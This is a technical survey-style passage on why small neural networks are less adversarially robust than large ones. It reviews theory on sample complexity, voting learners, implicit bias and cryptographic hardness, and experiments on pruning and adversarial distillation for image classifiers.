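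Counting parameters is also more complicated for pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed. In 2024, Kumar, Luo and Sellke extended the law to these networks using an effective parameter count, which includes the information about the training data contained in the choice of which weights to keep. A pruned network with a million remaining weights can therefore have an effective count above a million.

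A robust fit to the training images doesn't determine how well a network does on new images, and a large Lipschitz constant doesn't rule out robustness on them. The constant is the network's steepest slope anywhere in input space, and a network can be very steep in the empty region between two classes while its predictions stay constant around every real image.

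## Two further explanations: too little data and a poor training method

A network can withstand attacks on nearly all its training images and still fail on many new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, saw this in a wide residual network they adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 47% on the test set, about 50 points lower than on the training set. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so it generalised much better without attacks. They suggested that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images may be too few to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

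### One example for accuracy, ten for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues also constructed a simple task on which robust learning provably needs more data than ordinary learning. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g.$$

Here $\theta$ is a hidden list of $d$ numbers with Euclidean length $\sqrt d$, $g$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. The ideal linear classifier has weights $w = \theta$. If $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, a learner can reach at least 99% ordinary accuracy by setting $w = yx$ from a single labelled example.

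Suppose $d = 3{,}072$, $\sigma = 4$ and every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$. In each coordinate the noise is four times as large as the signal, but it mostly cancels over 3,072 coordinates, so the classifier built from one example is right on about 99.9% of new inputs. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 makes it wrong on about 98% of them. The attacker can shift the weighted sum by $0.5\sum_i |w_i|$, which is about 5,100 because the weights are noisy, while the average signal is about 3,100. If the learner averages $yx$ over ten examples, the weights become less noisy, the attacker's shift falls to about 2,000, and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

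For an attack of size $\varepsilon$, averaging succeeds once there are on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learner does noticeably better than guessing under attack. This lower bound holds for models of any size and for learners with unlimited computing time. The attacker in the proof uses a single perturbation for each class, chosen without looking at the classifier.

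Bubeck and colleagues put an upper limit on the difference. They showed that a learner with unlimited computing time needs only about $\log M$ examples to choose among $M$ candidates. The Gaussian task involves essentially $2^d$ possible distributions, so such a learner can learn it robustly from about $d$ examples.

They extended the bound to infinitely many distributions, with slightly less robustness. If a neural network with $m$ weights and $\ell$ layers can generate close imitations of each class, the number of examples needed is at most of order $m\ell$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. This guarantee is weak for photographs. An image generator with ten million weights gives a bound far above the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so that dataset could still be too small.

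### A larger model that needs less data

The lower bound for the Gaussian task applies equally to small and large networks, so it doesn't explain why large ones are more robust. A shortage of data could explain this if small networks needed more examples than large ones to become equally robust. One would usually expect the opposite, because a larger class contains more models that fit the training data but are wrong on other data.

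Schmidt and colleagues' other task shows that a larger model can need less data. It resembles Nakkiran's list of weak clues, except that the learner must also discover whether each clue tends to match the label $y$ or its opposite. Each of the $d$ input values is $+1$ or $-1$ and equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$, where $\theta_i$ is a hidden sign.

Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $\tau = 0.1$ and an attacker can change each value by 0.1. A linear classifier built from one example misclassifies only about one unperturbed input in 30,000, but the attacker can shift the sum by 1,000, which exceeds the classifier's average signal of 400. The linear classifier with $w = \theta$ is robust because its signal is 2,000. A linear learner needs more examples to get close enough to $\theta$, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that at this noise level the number grows roughly as $\sqrt d$.

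As in Nakkiran's task, rounding every value first undoes the attack, so one example is enough for robustness. Rounding takes extra neurons, so when both models are given the same single example, the larger one is robust and the smaller one is not. This happens even though the smaller model class contains a robust classifier and the calculation is trivial for both. On MNIST, adding a rounding step also reduced the number of training images needed for robustness.

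### A robust classifier that no amount of data identifies

A linear learner succeeds on that task with enough examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found a class of classifiers for which no fixed number of examples is enough for a proper learner, which must return a member of the class. This limit does not extend to improper learners, which may return any classifier.

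A small version of the construction has six points, far enough apart that their regions of allowed perturbations do not overlap. The class contains 15 classifiers, one for each way of choosing two of the six points. Every classifier outputs $+1$ almost everywhere, including at all six points. It has one weak spot near each of its two chosen points, a perturbed version of that point that it labels $-1$. No two classifiers share a weak spot.

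This class has VC dimension 1. To label two points in every possible way, it would need one classifier that labels both points $-1$ and another that labels only the first $-1$. But in this construction, no two classifiers label the same point $-1$. In ordinary learning, a VC dimension of 1 means that a few examples are enough.

Now suppose that four of the six points are picked at random and that all examples are drawn from those four, always with the label $+1$. One classifier has its two weak spots near the two unused points, so it is perfectly robust on these data. Consider a learner that has seen two different examples. Of the four points it has not seen, two are in use and two are not, and it cannot tell which from the data. It must still return a classifier with two weak spots. Even if it places both near unseen points, on average one of them is near a point in use, which gives an average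 robust error of 25%.

The same argument works for any number of examples $m$, with $3m$ points, $m$ weak spots per classifier and data drawn from $2m$ of the points. For 50,000 examples, it uses 150,000 points, and the average robust error is still at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues then combined the classes for all values of $m$ into one, which still has VC dimension 1. For any training set size, every proper learner fails on some distribution, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier for that distribution.

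More computing time does not help, because the data lack the information needed to choose among the many classifiers in the class that have zero robust training error. Of the three parts of the error, the representation part is zero, and the optimisation part is also zero for a learner that minimises robust training error exactly, so all of that learner's error comes from the data part.

An improper learner can return the majority vote of three different classifiers from the six-point class. Since no two share a weak spot, at least two of the three output $+1$ at every point, so the vote is perfectly robust. The vote takes about three times as much storage as a single classifier.

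If small neural networks behaved like this class, a large network could have higher robust accuracy by acting as a vote of small ones. The small networks' lower accuracy would not come from a limit on what they can represent, since a robust small network would exist. It would not come from a limit on computation either, since even a learner with unlimited time would fail to find that network.

It is doubtful that small networks behave like this. In the construction, each classifier has its own weak spots by design, but perturbations that fool one trained network often fool others too, and a vote does not protect against a weakness the networks share. Improper learning also does not always require a larger model. For the six-point class, the constant answer $+1$ is perfectly robust and simpler than any member of the class.

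### Votes of many models

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension. Their procedure was complicated, and the number of examples it needed could grow exponentially with the VC dimension $v$. Two papers from 2026 removed the exponential growth with much simpler voting procedures.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) studies a learner that uses bagging. The learner draws many random samples from its training set, with replacement. On each sample it finds a member of the class with the lowest robust training error, and it returns the majority vote of these members. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the vote's robust error after $n$ examples is at most of order $v/n$.

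The vote works because an attacker has to find one perturbation of an image that fools at least half of the classifiers. Small perturbations may fool each classifier on a large share of new images, but the vote can still be robust if different perturbations fool different classifiers.

The number of classifiers in the vote depends on the class's dual VC dimension, which can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$, or 2,047 for $v = 10$. Montasser also proved that some classes require this many classifiers. For those classes, a learner that can use the class only by requesting minimisers of robust training error fails if it requests fewer, however many examples it has. For many natural classes, though, the dual VC dimension is much closer to $v$.

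A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) obtained the same rate with a different vote. It also gave the best possible rate for classes without a perfectly robust member. Its learner trains a separate classifier on each subset of the $n$ training examples. There are $2^n$ subsets, so a practical version would train on only a sample of them.

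Their proof removes each training example in turn and counts how often the vote over the remaining examples fails on the removed one. Suppose this happens for $q$ examples, and fix one successful perturbation for each:

1. For each of the $q$ examples, at least half of the classifiers trained without it are wrong on its perturbation. Every classifier trained with it is right there, because it has zero robust training error.
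2. A classifier's mistakes on these perturbations therefore reveal which examples its subset left out. If it makes $r$ mistakes, its subset must omit $r$ particular examples, which is true of at most $2^{n-r}$ subsets.
3. A counting argument shows that at least one subset in 16 yields a classifier with $q/5$ or more mistakes. But a class of VC dimension $v$ can produce only about $(eq/v)^v$ different patterns of mistakes, so many of these subsets must share a pattern.
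4. If $q$ were much larger than $v$, more subsets would have to share a pattern than step 2 allows. The calculation gives $q \le 60v$.

The vote therefore fails on at most $60v$ of the $n$ removed examples, so its error on new examples is of order $v/n$. With 50,000 examples, $60v/n$ is below 100% only if $v$ is below about 830. Standard image networks can fit CIFAR-10 even with randomly assigned labels, so their VC dimension is at least in the tens of thousands, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them.

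Both papers also treat minimising robust training error as a single step, but adversarial training only approximates it. Montasser points out that if this step is efficient and the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, robust learning is efficient too. So if the class has moderate dual VC dimension, any computational limit on improper robust learning must come from the difficulty of fitting the training set robustly.

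Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote can be seen as a kind of overparameterisation because it combines several models into a larger one, but they do not prove that it is equivalent to a wider network. They also give a condition under which a proper learner succeeds. There must be a whole number $k$ such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, a single member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than $1/k$ of the collection disagrees. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as $k\,v\log k$. For small networks, this means that one small network must be able to match any collection of them wherever the collection is nearly unanimous.

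### No extra cost in the worst case, an extra cost on one task

Hanneke and Shaeiri say that robustness incurs "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". This does not contradict Schmidt and colleagues, because the two results compare different quantities. A distribution-free guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of the data, including the hardest. Schmidt and colleagues studied data that are unusually easy to classify without an attacker.

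Linear classifiers on $d$ numbers have a VC dimension of about $d$. The table below gives orders of magnitude for $d = 3{,}072$ with a fixed target error and attack size, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Data | Examples for ordinary learning | Examples for robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian task | 1 | $\sqrt d \approx 55$ |
| Hardest distribution for linear classifiers | $d \approx 3{,}000$ | $d \approx 3{,}000$ |

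Robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning on the Gaussian task because ordinary learning there needs so few. On the hardest distribution, ordinary learning already needs about as many examples as robust learning. CIFAR-10 looks more like the Gaussian task, since networks reach high ordinary accuracy but much lower robust accuracy from the same training images.

Too little data probably accounts for some of the robust error of every CIFAR-10 network, because extra synthetic images raise robust accuracy. It explains the gap between small and large networks less well. If small networks lagged because they needed more examples, larger training sets should help them catch up. But with plentiful, good data, Bartoldson and colleagues' smaller networks did worse than the paper's formula predicted, and Li and Li's narrowest network did not even fit its attacked training images.

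### Gradient descent can prefer fragile networks

The training method may also be why a network that fits its training data is fragile. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this can happen in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their training set has $m$ inputs of Euclidean length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a substantial share in each of two classes.

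A robust network for these inputs is easy to write down. It has one neuron per training example, and each neuron responds only near its own example. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular, the neuron for $x_j$ has weights of about $2x_j/d$ and a bias of about $-1$, so its weighted sum is $1$ at $x_j$ and $-1$ at every other example. A perturbation of length $\sqrt d/4$ can change this sum by at most $\tfrac12$, so it can't change the network's answer.

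Training finds something else. Vardi and colleagues analysed gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once gradient flow classifies all the training data correctly, the weights $\theta$ of such a network $N_\theta$ approach, apart from their overall scale, a solution of the first-order conditions for the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

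Training therefore favours small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For linear classifiers, this also keeps the boundary as far as possible from the examples. In a ReLU network, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the examples, because neurons shared by many examples need less total weight than separate ones.

For $m = 1{,}000$ perpendicular inputs with $d = 3{,}072$, half in each class, one neuron can respond to the sum of the 500 positive inputs and another to the sum of the 500 negative ones. The quantity that training keeps small is then about 22 times smaller than with a separate neuron for each example, even without biases. But an attacker can push against all 500 inputs in a neuron's sum at once, so a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/m}$, about 1.8, is enough to bring the network to the point of changing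 its answer. The network with separate neurons withstands any perturbation of length up to almost 14.

Vardi and colleagues proved that every solution of the first-order conditions has this weakness. An attacker can change the network's classification of every training example by subtracting a single perturbation from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ with length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. It depends only on the training data, so it works against every network that gradient flow could reach.

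The theorem applies only when the number of training examples $m$ is at most about $d/3$ for perpendicular inputs, or roughly $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor, for random inputs. But in experiments, the same perturbation also changed nearly all the labels when there were many more examples than dimensions.

Related work considers data that form clusters of similar inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies the first-order conditions for such data, under which each neuron's weights are again a weighted sum of training inputs. Training then yields a network that classifies new inputs well but is easy to attack, even though robust networks exist. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weights an average of several cluster centres. For example, if one class contained both cars and ships, a neuron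 might respond to a blend of the two without separating them. An attacker can then change an input in the direction opposite to the blend. Li, Pan and colleagues also observed this averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and argue that more detailed supervision can make networks more robust.

These failures come from the training method rather than a computational limit. Vardi and colleagues' robust network has a simple formula, so a program could construct it after reading the training data once.

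### Why these results do not explain the gap

All three papers are about ordinary training, but the gap on RobustBench is between networks trained adversarially. The theorems don't cover adversarial training, which would penalise the sharing of neurons that makes Vardi and colleagues' networks fragile.

These results also show no advantage for larger networks. Vardi and colleagues' negative result holds at every width, and in their experiments, changing the width did not change the size of the perturbation that flipped the labels. Their robust network needs at least as many neurons as training examples, so the paper does not show that a smaller network could be robust. If adversarially trained networks followed the same pattern, small and large ones would not differ in robust accuracy.

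The more relevant evidence comes from adversarial training itself. Results from Li and Li's MNIST networks and Ye and colleagues' gradually grown ResNet-18 suggest that standard adversarial training fails to find better weights. On MNIST, training failed at one size and succeeded at a larger one, so a poor method can produce a gap between smaller and larger networks. Experiments would have to determine how much of the CIFAR-10 gap arises this way.

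### Would a hard natural task yield cryptography?

If standard training misses good small networks, another efficient method might find them. Degwekar and colleagues offer a reason for optimism. They used cryptography to construct tasks on which robust learning is hard, then proved conversely that any task that is hard in their sense yields a one-way function.

The theorem assumes that an efficient program can generate examples of both classes, and it has two further conditions:

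- Some classifier is right on at least 90% of inputs from each class under every allowed perturbation.
- Some efficient attack holds every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

Applying this attack to random examples of each class produces two collections of perturbed inputs. They differ greatly, because the robust classifier can tell them apart. No efficient algorithm can distinguish them, because it would then be a classifier that defeats the attack. Cryptographers already knew how to build a one-way function from any two such collections. Roughly, the program that turns random bits into perturbed examples is hard to invert, because anyone who recovered the bits would also learn the class. The proof does not require the robust classifier to be efficient.

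Under further conditions, the task also gives a weak form of public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, the sender generates an example of the matching class and perturbs it adversarially. The receiver decrypts the bit by classifying the example with the robust classifier. The sender must be able to generate fresh examples, and the receiver must be able to create the task together with its robust classifier. The receiver's condition may fail for naturally occurring tasks.

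Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying images gave rise to cryptography. They therefore suggest that whenever a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find it. In their view, "we just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet". Natural tasks would then belong to World 5, where efficient robust learning is possible.

The theorem does not prove this optimistic reading. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so a hard image task would not contradict their beliefs. It would be surprising, though, for such a function to come from photographs, which nobody designed to hide anything. This is a reasonable intuition about images, and the theorem makes its consequences precise.

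Their definition of hardness is also very strict, as they acknowledge. A single attack, fixed in advance, must reduce every efficient learner nearly to guessing. The attacks used to measure published robust accuracies adapt to each network by using its gradients. CIFAR-10 networks also do far better under attack than the 10% that guessing would give. An image task could keep every efficient learner below, say, 80% robust accuracy and still not meet this definition, so the theorem would not apply to it.

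Degwekar and colleagues considered a weaker definition of hardness that lets the attack depend on the classifier. For any time limit $T$, they can construct one attack that defeats all classifiers running within that limit, but the attack itself may take longer than $T$. A one-way function must be hard to invert even with much more time than it takes to compute, so this attack is too slow to build one from. They don't know whether hardness in this weaker sense implies any cryptography.

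The theorem's main limitation in explaining the gap between small and large networks is that it applies only when efficient learners fail with models of every size they can produce. On the task of Garg and colleagues, an efficient learner succeeds with a large model, but none succeeds with a small one, so the theorem does not apply to this task. Photographs could be similar, because the efficient method that Degwekar and colleagues expect might exist but return only large networks.

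## Whether small robust networks can be made from large ones

Even if efficient training succeeds only with large networks, a large robust network can be the starting point for a small one. An engineer can prune the large network, deleting parts of it and retraining the rest, or distil it by training a separate small network (the student) to imitate it (the teacher). If the resulting network is more robust than the same small architecture trained from scratch, neither a representational nor a computational limit can explain the difference.

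### Removing whole filters

Each layer of a convolutional network consists of filters, and each filter scans the layer's input for one pattern. Removing the same share of filters from every layer leaves an ordinary, narrower network. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared two ways to train the same narrow architecture. First, they adversarially trained the narrow network from scratch. Second, they adversarially trained a wider network while pulling all but the strongest filters in each layer towards zero, and then removed the weak ones. For a fair comparison on CIFAR-10, they trained every network for 300 epochs and doubled the training time if the loss was still falling.

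The table shows robust accuracy under PGD attacks. The ResNet at width 16 is a full ResNet-18, and LeNet is a small early design. The "pruned" column gives the best result from pruning any of the wider networks, and the last column gives the share of the gap to width 16 that pruning closed.

| Network | Width | From scratch | Pruned | Width 16 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1 | 11.35% | 92.16% | 94.65% | 97% |
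| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10.00% | 32.41% | 38.65% | 78% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 34.40% | 38.01% | 49.31% | 24% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.45% | 43.17% | 49.31% | 10% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 44.99% | 47.19% | 49.31% | 51% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 47.28% | 48.00% | 49.31% | 35% |

The networks trained from scratch in the first two rows gave the same answer for every image. The 11.35% accuracy on MNIST is the share of test digits that are ones. The narrow MNIST network has two filters in its first layer, the number needed to round the pixels. Pruning produced a version of this network with 92% robust accuracy, so its architecture did not prevent it from being robust.

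The small network could even have learned from scratch with luckier initial weights. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing those weights with three optimisers, and ran each combination ten times. Nineteen of the 21 combinations collapsed in every run. In another, one run out of ten succeeded, and the average robust accuracy was 19.02%. If the nine failures stayed at 11.35%, the successful run must have reached about 88%. The remaining combination averaged 70.47%, so most of its runs must have succeeded. Ye and colleagues call these averages much worse than the pruned network's 92%, but the averages include collapsed runs.

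They also tested whether a small network could train successfully if it started with the initial weights of a wider one. The "lottery ticket hypothesis" suggests it might, because it holds that a small part of a large network can learn well alone if it keeps its original initial weights. Networks of width 1 collapsed regardless of which wider network their weights came from. At width 2, training succeeded with weights from a network of width 8 but failed with weights from width 4 or 16.

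The CIFAR-10 ResNets did not collapse, and pruning helped them much less. The gain was 3.6 points at width 1, a network of about 45,000 parameters, as calculated from its layer sizes. The gain hardly depended on how robust the wider network was. Pruning from width 2, which had 42.45% robust accuracy, gave 37.90%, and pruning from width 16 gave 37.99%. Ye and colleagues used the test images to choose which point in each run to report, so differences of less than a point could be chance.

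### Removing single weights

Most pruning methods delete individual weights rather than filters, and keep far more of the robustness. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts from an adversarially trained network and gives each weight an importance score. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent to minimise the loss on attacked images while using only the highest-scoring weights. It deletes the other weights and trains the remaining ones further.

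They tested the method on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 15.3 million parameters, using 500,000 extra training images. The unpruned network had 51.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack.

| Weights removed | Sparse network from scratch | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

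HYDRA closed 63% of the gap between the network trained from scratch and the unpruned one when it removed 99% of the weights. AutoAttack lowered the scores of pruned and unpruned networks by about the same amount, so the pruned networks' robustness doesn't seem to be an artefact of weak attacks.

Other pruning papers measured robustness less carefully. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed 26 methods and found that only nine of the papers had used AutoAttack. When they retested the available methods with it, they found that earlier PGD figures for CIFAR-10 were about 2 to 6 points too high. Robust accuracy also varied widely between methods, from 15.16% to 45.50% for a ResNet-18 with 99% of its weights removed. The best result came from HARP, a 2023 method that learns how many weights to keep in each layer. HARP started from a dense network with 49.48% robust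 accuracy, so removing 99% of the weights lowered robust accuracy by about 4 points.

The scores that decide which weights survive can be unstable, because a tiny change in them may swap many weights in or out. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, reduce this instability by adjusting the scores so that the loss stays low even when the scores shift slightly. HARP with this addition reached 50.34% under AutoAttack with 90% of a ResNet-18's weights removed, 49.50% with 95% removed and 42.98% with 99% removed. (Plain HARP scored 42.24% at 99% in these experiments, about 3 points less than in the 2024 benchmark, so differences of a few points between studies mean little.)

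A ResNet-18 pruned to about 560,000 weights, 5% of its 11 million, can therefore reach roughly the robust accuracy that standard adversarial training gives the full network. Both studies show how much robustness remains after pruning, but neither trained equally sparse networks from scratch, so they don't show how much more robustness pruning gives than training a sparse network directly.

### A sparse network in a wide frame

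This does not show that an ordinary network with 560,000 parameters can do the same. A layer in the last stage of ResNet-18 has 512 filters, each with 4,608 incoming weights. If pruning keeps 1% of the weights, spread evenly across the filters, all 512 filters remain, with about 46 weights each. A dense layer with the same number of weights would have about 51 filters, each with about 460 weights. The pruned layer can respond to ten times as many different patterns, although each response depends on fewer inputs.

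The positions of the surviving weights also carry information, which is why Kumar, Luo and Sellke's effective parameter count allows for them. To record which 100,000 of 10 million weights survive, one needs

$$\log_2\binom{10^7}{10^5} \approx 808{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

Sehwag and colleagues found that storing the surviving weights with 8 bits each reduced accuracy by less than half a point. At that precision, the values of 100,000 weights take up 800,000 bits, the same amount of space as the list of their positions.

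In the same paper, Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 with ordinary training and 0% robust accuracy, and searched for the best half of its weights to delete. They left the remaining weights unchanged. The resulting network had 43.5% robust accuracy, so all of its robustness came from the choice of which weights to delete.

Filter pruning gives up most of this freedom and usually lowers robust accuracy more. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of the filters from VGG-16, leaving about a quarter of the weights, robust accuracy fell to 38.0%. It was 49.5% when they removed 90% of the weights individually. In the 2024 benchmark, the best filter-pruned ResNet-18 did better, with 44.30% at 90% sparsity, but most methods lost more accuracy by removing filters than by removing the same share of individual weights.

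The implications of these results for the robust accuracy gap depend on which small networks we mean. Some networks with few nonzero weights, in any arrangement, are surprisingly robust, and efficient methods find them. For narrow dense networks, the evidence comes from filter pruning, which yields modest gains on CIFAR-10.

### Training a small network to imitate a large one

Distillation leaves the student's architecture free, so the student can be an ordinary dense network. In adversarial distillation, an attack perturbs each training image to mislead the student, and the student learns to give the perturbed image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the image. A common form of the loss is

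$$-\sum_{c} p_T(c \mid x)\,\log p_S(c \mid x+\delta),$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class $c$. The teacher's answer can be more informative than a label. For a blurry photograph, it might be 60% cat and 35% dog instead of simply "cat".

Methods differ in how they use the teacher. ARD, the oldest in common use, uses a loss of this kind. RSLAD also uses the teacher's outputs to construct the attack, IAD relies less on the teacher where it seems unreliable, AdaAD involves the teacher in the search for perturbations, and IGDM makes the student's gradients resemble the teacher's. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) compares all five with a ResNet-18 student and two teachers. The table gives the student's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the end of training.

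| Method | Teacher with 66.10% | Teacher with 57.71% |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |

The more robust teacher produced much worse students with every method. Its best student was 22 points behind it, while the less robust teacher's best student came within 5 points of its teacher. The choice of teacher changed the average result by about 10 points, more than the choice of method did.

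Some of the damage is avoidable. SAAD, the method in Lee and Chung's earlier paper, weights each training image according to whether an attack on the student also lowers the teacher's confidence. With a strong teacher, ResNet-18 reached 50.14% robust accuracy using SAAD, compared with 41.66% using ARD and 44.42% using RSLAD. The more compact MobileNet-V2 reached 41.24% using ARD with the same teacher, almost matching ResNet-18 with that method.

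The newest methods add little to this. For a ResNet-18 trained with both AdaAD and IGDM, *CARD* (2026) raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by 0.17 points. Its effects on MobileNet-V2 were mixed. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) uses one set of perturbed images to challenge the student and another on which the teacher does well. It reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the methods it compares, for two student architectures.

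These distilled students are all well below the best 18-layer networks trained without a large robust teacher. Lee and Chung's list of possible teachers includes a ResNet-18 with 55.54% robust accuracy and the PreActResNet-18 with 58.50%, both trained with large amounts of synthetic data. So distillation can improve on standard training with the original images, but a ResNet-18 can be considerably more robust than distillation has made it.

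### Images that defeat every small network

Lee and Chung attribute the failures of distillation to limits on what small networks can represent. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten random starts for each of six methods: standard adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. They took each network at the epoch with its highest robust test accuracy and attacked it on all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD. They call an image "robustly unlearnable" for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack, and "learnable" if all 60 classified it correctly.

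| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Almost 18% of the training images are ones that every MobileNet-V2 fails on, compared with about 3% for the largest network. The number of such images also rises with the strength of the attack. For ResNet-18, it is 38 at a perturbation limit of 2/255, 642 at 4/255 and 7,865 at 10/255.

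Lee and Chung also tried to reconstruct images from the activations in a ResNet-18's second-to-last layer. The reconstructions of learnable images contained recognisable objects, while those of unlearnable images were distorted or just noise. They conclude that larger architectures can use robust features of the unlearnable images that smaller ones "cannot represent well under adversarial training".

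### Why a confident teacher does harm

Suppose there are only two classes, and a student has no useful information about an image, so it gives the correct class a probability of 50%. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's logit for the correct class is $p_S - p_T$, where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give that class. If the teacher gives it 99%, the gradient is $-0.49$, and every training step pushes the student towards the correct answer. Since the student can't use the feature that the teacher relies on, it can fit the teacher's answer only by memorising accidental details of that image. If the teacher also gives 50%, the gradient is zero, and training doesn't push the student to memorise anything.

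Lee and Chung proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. As in Li and Li's model, inputs consist of signal and noise patches. Most training inputs carry a feature $u$, and a few carry a feature $v$. Both teachers classify inputs with $u$ correctly and confidently. One does the same for inputs with $v$, while the other assigns them equal probability of belonging to either class. The student can't respond to $v$, because the theoretical model keeps all of the student's weights perpendicular to it.

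In every case the student learns $u$. Its loss on the inputs with $u$ then becomes small, so they hardly influence training. With the confident teacher, or in ordinary adversarial training with hard labels, training keeps fitting the inputs with $v$ until the student memorises the noise in at least one of them. An attacker can exploit this memorised pattern in new inputs, so the student's robust error is about one half or more, even on inputs with $u$. With the uncertain teacher, or if no training input has $v$, robust error on inputs with $u$ tends to zero.

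The same pattern holds on CIFAR-10. Lee and Chung built training sets from learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, ResNet-18s lost robust test accuracy under standard adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but not with an uncertain teacher.

They measure a teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its class probabilities, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which is 0 when the teacher is certain and 2.30 when it gives all ten classes equal probability. The average entropy over the hard images predicts how well a ResNet-18 student will do, but the teacher's own robust accuracy does not.

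| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Entropy on hard images | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 1.906 | 55.47% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 1.582 | 53.48% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 0.872 | 44.39% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 0.198 | 41.85% |

The student figures in this table probably come from PGD rather than AutoAttack, so they are comparable with each other but not with the teachers' scores. Across a wider set of 19 teachers, the correlation between entropy and student accuracy was above 0.9.

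### Do the hard images reveal a representational limit?

Lee and Chung give good evidence for their explanation of why confident teachers do harm, but not for their claim that small architectures cannot represent the necessary features. All 60 attempts used stochastic gradient descent with the same schedule, so their failure doesn't prove that no suitable weights exist. The set of images counted as unlearnable can only shrink as researchers try more methods.

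Results broken down by training method suggest that the method matters as much as the architecture. The next table shows, for each method, how many images all ten networks trained with it misclassified. The confident teacher is the last one in the previous table, and the uncertain teacher is the first.

| Architecture | Adversarial training | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
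| MobileNet-V2 | 13,898 | 13,357 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 8,360 | 8,047 | 10,464 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2,816 | 2,713 | 9,744 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 2,608 | 2,579 | 9,682 |

With the uncertain teacher, WideResNet-34-10 fails on almost as many images as ResNet-18, although it has about four times as many parameters. With the confident teacher, it fails on only about 2,600, so its architecture does not explain the roughly 7,000 additional failures with the uncertain teacher. The uncertain teacher's training signal only weakly favors fitting those images. A network can therefore fail on an image in all ten runs because of the training signal alone, and this may also explain some of the smaller networks' failures.

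The number of learnable images also doesn't rise steadily with size. WideResNet-34-10 has fewer than ResNet-18, but it has many more images that only some of its 60 networks classify correctly, about 32,000 against 23,000. If large networks vary more from run to run, there will be fewer images that all 60 misclassify, even if each network is no better on average. This variation may explain part of the fall from 8,979 to 1,559.

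ResNet-18 can also fit its "unlearnable" images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of these images, trained a ResNet-18 on the full training set and continued past its best epoch. The network reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy changed over training almost as it did with the correct labels. ResNet-18 therefore has weights that classify these images robustly, at least against the attack used in training. Nobody has found weights that do so through features that also help on new images.

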